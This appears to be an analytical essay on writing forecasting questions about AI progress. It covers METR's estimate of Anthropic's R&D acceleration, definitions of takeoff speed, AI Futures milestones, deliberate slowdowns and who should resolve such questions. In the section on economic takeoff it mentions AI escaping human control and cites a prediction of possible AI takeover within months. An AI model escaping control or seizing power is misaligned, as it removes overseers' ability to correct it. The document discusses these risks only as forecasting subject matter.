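The main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a date and a score, and METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees could start using them. This puts internal and public models on the same timeline and counts progress from when a model can help with research.

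Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. A jump and a lasting acceleration can look identical in the first year. If the index normally rises ten points a year, a one-off gain of nine points makes it rise 19 points that year and ten the next. The newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

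METR's published figures differ according to what they take into account:

| Figure | Acceleration factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | AECI scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed |
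| All developers included | 1.4 | The same comparison with other companies' models added |
| Overall judgement | About 2 | All the evidence, including what METR could not publish; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the design of the index. The design depends on an assumption about how far apart tasks are in difficulty, since test results show only which tasks are harder, not how much harder. A model that begins to solve the hardest tasks gains many more points if the analyst assumes those tasks are far apart in difficulty than if the analyst assumes they are close together.

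With an old pace of ten points a year, the same results could mean a gain of 11, 19 or 29 points since October 2025, depending on that assumption. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so adding more models might not be enough to determine which is right. A forecasting question based on the index should specify the assumptions as well as the index.

One interpretation of the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 an overestimate. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real progress. In that case, 1.9 may be about right.

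Most members of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, and the evidence for messier work is much thinner.

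Question writers should also be careful about copying the length of the measurement period, which is another weakness. Even with about twelve months of data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The draft question above about a threefold acceleration accepts any three-month period, in which a company may finish only one or two models, so a single strong model could push the estimate past three. A twelve-month period would be safer, but the question would resolve later.

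### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. This estimate has substantial uncertainty and does not apply to the whole year. METR judged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews show why it is difficult to attribute faster progress to AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. The twelvefold uplift they reported came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

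With an acceleration factor of 1.9, crediting AI with 80% of the increase gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This is close to the 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive from METR's assessment, which led them to shorten their forecasts. But the calculation combines a measurement of the past year with a guess about the present. If AI's share had started low and averaged 50% over the year, AI would have contributed a factor of 1.45 to the measured acceleration.

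In the public version, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that could narrow this down. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

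Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He may well be right, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis, so a question resolved by METR's headline figure depends on trust in METR.

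### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Before it began this work, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

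In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR could read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also acknowledged there that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. From the private version's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

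The public statement was literally true, but at 1.97, a year of progress falls short of a doubling by only about eleven days of progress at the old pace, a difference far too small to measure. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A resolver with only the public report would have answered No to a question about a doubling, without learning how close the call was.

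METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. It also considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks the change through successive versions of the company's public share offering documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

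METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day, Cotra compared it with the policy and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks). There, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

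On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a forecasting question that named either page as its only source would not yet have resolved Yes.

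### The words that decided the answer

Several questions that sound alike would have had different answers on 10 November 2026:

| Question | Answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic stated that it met its threshold for dramatic acceleration? | Yes | The policy accepts expectations |
| Has Anthropic stated that one of its current models met it? | No | Expectations about future models do not count |
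| Has METR estimated that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before? | Yes | "About" covers 1.9 |
| Is METR's main AECI estimate at least 2? | No | 1.9 is below 2 |
| Is the estimate at least 2 with all developers included? | No | Progress elsewhere brings it down to 1.4 |
| On METR's central figures, has AI's contribution alone doubled the pace? | No | AI's part comes to about 1.7 |

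The answers about the main estimate depend on a difference smaller than the measurement error. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2, before allowing for the other assumptions. A threshold of 3 would have been much easier to apply that November, because no figure in METR's ranges was above 3.

**Baseline.** Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's baseline could be higher or lower than METR's. Suppose the AECI rose 10 points a year during METR's baseline period and has risen 19 points a year since, an acceleration factor of 1.9. If three successive model generations within the baseline period had improved by 12 points a year, the factor under the policy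 would be 1.6. If AI had already contributed one of the 10 points, the baseline without AI would be 9 and the factor 2.1.

Both adjustments are realistic. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so the average may well be lower than the fastest sustained rate. But its engineers had been using Claude Code since early 2025, so the last months of the baseline may already reflect some help from AI.

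An older baseline would avoid most of that help, but it could also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted unseen data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, apparently driven by reasoning models. A baseline that ends before those models appeared will usually make later progress look faster, even if AI contributed nothing to the research. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to use the fastest rate instead of the average, but a question writer still has to turn that rate into dates or a number.

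Including expectations in "observe or expect" makes sense for a safety policy. By the time benchmark trends show a doubling, the research that caused it is already over, and the safeguards may come too late. Anthropic would also need about a year of faster progress before it could observe two years' worth of progress in one.

The same words are a serious flaw in a forecasting question, because they let it resolve Yes when the company's beliefs change, whatever happens to the models afterwards. Outsiders also cannot check those beliefs, because METR lists forecasts of metrics for future models among the material it could not publish. If Anthropic's expectation turns out to be wrong, the statement of 10 November will still have met the policy's wording. It is better to ask separately whether the company will announce that it expects a doubling and whether an evaluator will later measure one.

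The word **"plausible"** made the condition about causes fairly easy to meet. METR's guess of 80% is uncertain, and some of Anthropic's own researchers might put AI's share much lower, but few of them would call a substantial contribution implausible. If the policy had required Anthropic to show that AI caused most of the doubling, the answer would have depended on the redacted evidence, and the public could not have checked it.

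The condition also applies to the doubling as a whole, so the policy can count a doubling that came partly from hiring and other improvements, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part. Under a stricter rule, AI's contribution alone would have to double the pace. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would then have to reach 2.25 times its original level.

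The remaining condition, that continuing the trend should lead to even greater acceleration, has received much less attention. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A resolver can therefore quote METR's conclusion but can't examine the reasons for it.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, based on METR's tests of public models. A question with a deadline in 2028 should therefore state how it will resolve if the benchmarks behind the index can no longer distinguish the best models, since a ceiling in the tests would look like a slowdown in AI progress.

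## Questions about takeoff speed

Takeoff speed refers to how long AI takes to get from one level of capability, such as human level, to a much higher one, whereas an acceleration factor gives the pace of AI progress at one time. A question about takeoff speed therefore needs a start, an end and a way to date both.

The usual labels don't help much because sources define them differently. According to AI Impacts' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. On one Manifold market, anything up to six months counts as fast.

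### Months between milestones

Metaculus has two questions that start from its weakly general AI milestone, which includes a Turing test and a video game. One of them, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) by Matthew Barnett, covers the months from that milestone to the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

The other question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), covers the time from the first weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The superintelligent AI must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including professional sport and research worthy of a Nobel Prize. It may design other machines to do the work, such as robots that play football, and it has a week to learn any task it can't already do.

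| Date | Median months to oracle | Median months to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20.8 | 48 |
| November 2024 | 19.7 | 42.2 |
| Early 2025 (oracle), mid-2025 (superintelligence) | 19.1 | 29.9 |
| Late October 2025 | 22.4 | 32.6 |

Over these thirteen months, forecasters on Metaculus cut the median for superintelligence by about a third and hardly changed the median for the oracle. They disagreed widely about both. In October 2025, the middle half of the oracle distribution ran from 5 months to 13 years. In mid-2025, the same range for superintelligence ran from 8 months to 10 years, and forecasters gave a 12% chance of more than 50 years.

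A weak starting event makes the interval longer. A system could pass the tests for weakly general AI, which don't cover AI research, years before AI can automate that research. Suppose a system passes in January 2027, AI takes over all AI research in January 2030, and superintelligence follows that July. The question would resolve at 42 months, although what most people mean by takeoff lasted six months. A late Turing test would make the interval too short.

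The end may be even harder to date. Showing that an AI matches the best humans at every task takes an enormous number of comparisons, and a company might keep such a system secret. The question stays open if nobody ever declares that the milestone has been reached.

Questions about takeoff speed can stay open for more than a century. The oracle question closes in 2200 and is scheduled to resolve in 2300, and the superintelligence question closes in 2150. Either can resolve sooner, but only after both of its milestones have happened. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, a forecaster who correctly expected a six-month takeoff gets a score in March 2028, while one who correctly expected a thirty-year takeoff has to wait until 2057 and has little reason to keep the forecast up to date in the meantime.

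A fixed window would solve the scoring problem. The question "Will a superintelligent oracle exist within 12 months of the arrival of weakly general AI?" would have an answer a year after weakly general AI arrives, whether takeoff is fast or slow. It would not distinguish a two-year takeoff from a twenty-year one, but a second question with a longer window could recover some of that information.

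### Shares of tasks and votes

Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a different interval. It starts when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when AI could readily do all of them. Assuming that AI reaches the 100% threshold by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that the interval lasts less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten.

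Davidson also gave lower probabilities of 10%, 30% and 70% for the same interval in AI research alone. Both sets of probabilities reflect the same view of the technology. They differ because AI would probably be able to do 20% of AI research before it could do 20% of cognitive work in general, so the interval for research starts earlier and lasts longer. A question that doesn't specify "in AI research" or "in the whole economy" could easily get the wrong one of these forecasts.

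The interval that starts when AI could do 20% of tasks matches the idea of takeoff better than any that starts with a Turing test, but nobody publishes the share of tasks that AI could do. To measure it, a resolver would need a fixed list of tasks, fixed weights and a great many tests. AI may already have passed the 20% mark, which is especially easy to miss because jobs bundle tasks together, and an employer may have to reorganise a whole department before it can hand a fifth of the work to AI.

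One Manifold market resolves by user polls rather than measurement. Every month, Manifold users vote on whether weak AGI exists, and from September 2024 they also vote on superintelligence in a similar poll. The polls define neither term, except that the system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. The market resolves Yes if the superintelligence poll gets more Yes than No votes before the AGI poll first does, or within six months afterward.

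The market's description presents polling as more scientific than letting one person choose the criteria. Polling guarantees a dated answer once the first poll has passed, which few takeoff questions can do. But it measures the time between two changes of opinion. If voters keep raising their standard for AGI, the measured period will start late and takeoff will look faster, even though the AI is no different. A new group of voters could have the same effect.

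Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* relies on experts instead. It requires both superintelligence and significant disruptive change within six months of the first AGI, and an AI counts as AGI if experts generally agree that it is one. The criteria don't specify which experts count or how to tell whether they agree. When Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, a trader could not have told from the wording whether the six months had begun.

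The standard for disruption is also low. It takes only one or two items from a list that includes mass layoffs and solving an old mathematics problem.

The price of "Before 2030" fell from 42% to 20% in about a year, but these prices are weak evidence of what people believed. The price of "After 2030 / Never" was 76% on the earlier date and 84% on the later one, so the two options added up to 118% and then 104%. The options also leave out 2030 itself.

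### Capability and the economy

All of these intervals concern capability, or people's opinions of it. Economic takeoff is how quickly output grows as a result, and it depends on regulation, caution and how fast firms adopt the technology. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years for the economy to go from using AI for 20% of its tasks to more than 95%. This assumed that the AI did what people wanted, since AI that escaped human control would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

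The best-known economic test comes from *Arguments about fast takeoff*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Under this test, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows at roughly 3%, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

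The criteria should require the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending on the same day. The criteria should also cover the case in which output never doubles in a year.

Here is an imagined history that gets a different verdict from each test:

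- In January 2027, AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. In July, a system meets the criteria for weakly general AI.
- In January 2030, AI can do every cognitive task, and experts agree that it is AGI. Superintelligence follows in April, and by June it has produced several important new medicines.
- Laws and a shortage of factories hold back its use. World output grows 3% in 2030, then 20% a year from 2031 to 2034, and doubles during 2035.

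| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's expert-consensus market | Three months from AGI to superintelligence, with disruption by June | Fast |
| Bostrom's categories, measured from AGI to superintelligence | Three months | Moderate |
| Metaculus's superintelligence question | 33 months | Close to the October 2025 median |
| Davidson's interval | Three years | Close to Davidson's median |
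| Christiano's test | Output doubles over 2031–2034, before it doubles in 2035 | Slow |

Christiano's test can also count a takeoff as fast when AI itself improves gradually. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years but have little economic effect until it was nearly able to transform the economy. World output might then double in a single year with no four-year doubling beforehand.

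A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out when this would happen. Suppose AI can replace people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in one year when AI output goes from about equal to human output to three times as much. In the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, while human output grew 3% a year. The economy therefore grew by a factor of about 2.2 in those four years, so the takeoff was slow.

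If AI output grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people did. The economy would have grown by only 26% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast. The dividing line between fast and slow takeoff is roughly threefold annual growth in AI output. A forecaster who accepts this model can therefore replace a vague question about takeoff with one about how fast AI output grows, although someone would still have to separate AI output from the rest in national accounts.

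Output is also a late signal. If AI became able to overpower governments while world growth was still 3%, the test would not yet have detected a takeoff. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano himself predicted in November 2026 that AI progress was on course to become very rapid very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That would leave no time for a four-year doubling of output first.

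### Milestones from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has dropped the term AGI for most purposes and uses a series of narrower milestones. Two of them matter most here:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** An AI that can fully automate AI research and development. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.
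- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In November 2026, everyone who wrote that update thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They expect a short gap between the two milestones. Tadepalli disagrees in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), pointing out that their main new evidence, METR's assessment of Anthropic, concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long gap usually point to the need for data from other fields, and METR's findings have no bearing on that.

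Davidson also separates these questions in *Updates from METR report* (2026), where he updates strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. He thinks a doubled pace of progress rules out the view that compute is already a severe bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. A question about when SAR arrives therefore can't replace a question about what happens afterwards.

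Could an outsider tell that either milestone had been reached? The footnotes to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) give exact tests. To qualify as a SAR, an AI using 1% of the company's compute must match the research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) of a staff who are all as good as the company's best researcher. It must also be able to replace all the company's human coders using 5% of the company's compute.

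A company is unlikely to fire its researchers to find out whether it would regret doing so. An evaluator inside the company could run part of the test by having AI and top researchers choose experiments independently, then comparing the results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions preliminary results from a somewhat similar test by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. However, those tasks had verifiable answers, and the experts were not necessarily as good as the best researchers at a leading company. People outside the company would have to rely on an evaluator's word or on indirect signs such as hiring.

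TED-AI is easier to test in principle because it is defined by ordinary work. The AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once with half of the country's AI compute, but it does not have to do them all at once.

An outsider with access to the model could try it on a random sample of jobs. If it succeeded at 190 out of 200, the estimate would be 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. Even 200 trials would be very expensive, and they would be impossible if the company kept the model for internal use. Employment statistics would be much cheaper, but firms might take years to replace people with an AI that could do their jobs from the first day.

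An outsider probably could not date SAR without the company's help, and could date TED-AI only roughly. A six-month interval between two such dates would be mostly measurement error. Question writers would be safer asking about something an evaluator could publish, such as a finding that AI alone chose better experiments than a company's top researchers, although this is a narrower claim.

The definitions have also changed while the names stayed the same. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from April 2025, required a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to do the best researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The project's model at the time required the equivalent of 30 copies of each of the best researchers, all working 30 times faster. By December, an SAR only had to match the best researchers. Someone who compared SAR forecasts from the two dates without knowing this would mistake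 the effect of the easier definition for a change in the forecasters' views about AI.

Even the current tests use a baseline that changes over time, because they ask what an AI could do if someone dropped it into "the present day". A forecasting question should replace those words with a date. Otherwise the company's best researchers, its stock of compute and the list of remote jobs will all have changed by the time anyone applies the test.

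### Deliberate slowdowns

Any of these clocks may run slowly because people choose to slow AI down. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main reason was to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident prompted the decision.

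Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because a company may lose six weeks of its lead while its research continues and most of the lost time is recoverable.

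The timing of a slowdown also matters for an interval question. A delay before the starting milestone moves both dates without changing the interval, while a delay between the milestones lengthens it. Some policies cause both kinds of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but supports speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. One version is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

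Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. The interval between them would therefore grow by roughly one and a half to three months. If the interval would otherwise have lasted five months, the rule could push it past a six-month limit, and the takeoff would count as slow instead of fast even though the technology was the same. Anthropic's experimental waiting period of 14 days would add about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout takeoff.

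Forecasters can easily disagree about whether to allow for slowdowns without noticing. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear, because its documentation implied that the forecasts took slowdowns into account while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* resolved this by assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts use a looser condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anthropic's delay breaks the August condition but may not be substantial enough to break the November one.

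A question writer can ignore slowdowns, make the question conditional on there being none, or void the question if one occurs. This choice can greatly change the correct forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology would allow a takeoff within six months. People are more likely to intervene if AI looks dangerous, so say they slow it down in 60% of the cases where a fast takeoff is possible and 10% of the others. Assume any slowdown stretches takeoff beyond six months.

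| Question | Correct forecast of a takeoff within six months |
|---|---|
| Ignoring slowdowns: will it happen? | 20% |
| Conditional: will it happen, if nobody slows AI down? | 31% |
| Hypothetical: would it happen at the fastest feasible pace? | 50% |

A question that **ignores slowdowns** resolves on what actually happens, which is what a government planning for the next few years needs to know. But two forecasters could both give a probability of 20% for different reasons. One might think a fast takeoff is technically likely but expect a strong political response, while the other thinks it is technically unlikely and expects no response. The resolution won't show which of them was right about AI.

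The conditional version removes the direct effect of a slowdown, but 31% is still well below 50% because the cases without a slowdown are disproportionately those in which AI was never going to take off quickly, so nobody intervened. Readers often treat a conditional forecast as an estimate of what the technology would do if left alone, which would be badly wrong here. That estimate is 50%, but in the 35% of cases with a slowdown, nobody would ever observe what would have happened without one.

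**Voiding** the question gives the same 31% if the rule is in the criteria from the start, because a conditional question is annulled anyway when its condition fails. Deciding to void it afterwards works much worse, because an administrator would have to judge whether a slowdown was large enough to matter, and forecasters would not have known the threshold. A rule that voided the question after any slowdown would have discarded every forecast because of Anthropic's six-week slowdown, whose effect may come to two or three days.

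A third rule voids the question only if there was a slowdown and the takeoff was slow. A fast takeoff still counts as Yes after a slowdown, since it would surely have been fast without one. This rule removes some of the No answers and none of the Yes answers, so the correct forecast is higher than under either of the other rules whenever a slowdown might fail to prevent a fast takeoff.

For most purposes, the main question should be the version that ignores slowdowns, with a separate question on whether a slowdown occurs. Any conditional version needs a threshold that someone can check. For example, a slowdown could count if laws or publicly announced company policies keep the leading developer from training new frontier models, or from using them for research, for at least 60 days in total between the two milestones. Five 14-day waiting periods would meet this threshold, but a single six-week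 delay would not. The rule would not count delays that a company keeps secret. It would also exclude chip shortages, which slow AI just as effectively but are not chosen by anyone.

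## Choosing who settles the answer

Even well-written criteria need someone to apply them. Who does this hardly matters when a public record contains the answer, but companies keep much of the evidence about AI research private, and deciding whether a milestone such as full automation has been reached takes judgement. There are six main options.

| Resolver | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
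| A named dataset | Anyone can check the answer | It measures something slightly different from the claim |
| The question's author | Knows what the question is for | Leaves, or has bet on the answer |
| A standing council of experts | Can rule on hypotheticals and unforeseen cases | Dissolves before long-running questions fall due |
| A later survey of experts | Produces a number even when the facts are disputed | Forecasters end up predicting opinion |
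| An outside evaluator with private access | Sees evidence that other resolvers can't | The company controls access, and readers can't check the result |
| An AI system | Fast and cheap, and forecasters can try it out beforehand | Gives a definite answer when it ought to annul |

### Datasets, authors and evaluators

Question writers who name a dataset still have to choose how to use it. Polymarket, where people bet on events with cryptocurrency, has run two markets on which company would lead in AI at the end of June. Both used the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers in blind comparisons. The leaderboard has a "style control" setting that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. This setting was off for *Which company has best AI model end of June?* and on for *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, so the two markets could correctly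 resolve to different companies on the same day. The rules break exact ties by alphabetical order, but if the leaderboard disappears permanently, they call for "another resolution source" without naming one.

An official announcement can be a poor record too. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives the rules of a market on Kalshi, an American prediction exchange. Only an award from the Clay Mathematics Institute counts, and the solution must be a positive proof, not a counterexample, unless the market allows one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported in September that mathematicians at OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". This solves the official problem, which accepts a proof in either direction, but a trader could still argue that a blow-up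 is a counterexample to the claim that flows stay smooth. The market could also stay open long after AI has solved the problem, because it depends on when the institute awards the prize.

A question's author can settle cases that no dataset covers. If no test gives a clear result for Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the author will resolve the market to their own probability that an existing AI could have won after four months of one engineer's work. They promised not to trade. The rule lets people forecast a hypothetical, but they have to guess what one person will think of it.

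A question's author may also leave before it is resolved. RemNi's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was one of a family of Manifold markets asking whether AGI would arrive before some other event. RemNi deleted the account, so moderators had to decide what counted as AGI. One proposal was to copy the criteria of another market, which requires a strict adversarial Turing test. A moderator collecting views on the criteria disclosed a heavy bet on No. The moderator thought a definition based on replacing remote workers would be harder to meet than the Turing test, and leaned towards the test to avoid any accusation of bias. Leaning against one's own bet is also a poor reason to choose a definition. A question writer can prevent this by naming a successor and copying the full criteria into the question on the first day.

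Some questions let people with known opposing views settle the answer. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves Yes if either "Eliezer or Paul" acknowledges that an AI has done it, meaning the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who had publicly disagreed about how likely this was. The one who thought it more likely could therefore settle the question alone. Requiring both to acknowledge it would be more convincing, but would let the other block a Yes resolution. The choice hardly matters for a gold medal, since a score is easy to check, but it would matter a great deal for a question about "superintelligence".

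Outside evaluators can use evidence that none of these resolvers would see, but the public may have to take their word for the result, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows. Evaluators can make the result easier to accept by publishing their method and threshold before they see the data. They could also offer to publish only a Yes or No, which reveals less about a company's research than the underlying numbers and might persuade more companies to cooperate.

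### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

The council that came with the AI Forecasting Dictionary was the most direct attempt to solve this problem for AI questions. It began in 2019, when its organisers recruited AI researchers to volunteer their judgement to any forecasting project that needed it.

Some of the questions they had in mind, like the one about a high school mathematics exam, concern things that AI could probably do but nobody has tried. The council could also compare results when researchers switched benchmarks, settle the meaning of terms, or judge how promising a line of research looked.

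The plan for the AI Forecasting Resolution Council was for at least five members from different organisations to meet roughly every quarter and decide by majority vote, without having to give reasons. According to its request form, anyone making a request should give its exact wording, and forecasters should know that wording too. This is sensible because if the council reworded a question when it met, it would be answering one that nobody had forecast.

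The council does not seem to have lasted. Its organisers had planned a first round of about a year, and its request form still contains placeholder text. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, again proposes a "resolution council" for many of its questions, which someone would still have to set up. One of the questions asks for the council's best estimate of the computation used in the largest training run by 2050.

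A council for long-range questions therefore needs money and a way to replace members, which would be hard for volunteers to provide. Its members may also know no more than the forecasters. The 2023 list raises this problem for a question about how much extinction risk comes from a larger training run, where the council's answer would be another forecast.

### The panel's "rapid" scenario

A survey can avoid some of this, since it needs experts only on the day of the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute used a future survey to settle a question put to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. In 2025 panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days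 or weeks.

People may well disagree in 2030 about which description fits best. The institute therefore asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario then. For the rapid scenario, the average expert answered 23%. The institute's report and announcement presented this predicted share as a 23% chance that the scenario would occur.

The two can be very different. Here are three imaginary panellists:

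| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| B | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |
| C | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |

For A, the expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. B also answers 23%, despite thinking rapid progress five times as likely as A does. Only C's answer equals C's probability of rapid progress, because C expects the whole panel to be right.

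All three should answer 23% because the institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards stating the average of the possible shares. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 20% for A, 4% for B and 0% for C. To answer well, a panellist would have to read three and a half pages of scenarios, know the scoring rule and do this calculation. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

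Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared the mistake to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. A forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote in 2020 did not mean he had a 55% chance of becoming president. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, because that is the most likely result.

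Under squared error, though, the best answer to the volcano question is 51%. Experts would nearly all agree on whether a volcano had erupted, so the expected share is the same as the probability. The institute's original presentation would have been reasonable for a question like that, but it doesn't work for a choice between three long descriptions of AI progress, any of which may only partly fit.

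Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load dishwashers. Bouchard argued that the lack of a slower option might push respondents towards expecting more progress. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached this level. If experts disagree that much about present capabilities, a split vote in 2030 is quite likely, which makes it more important to distinguish vote shares from probabilities.

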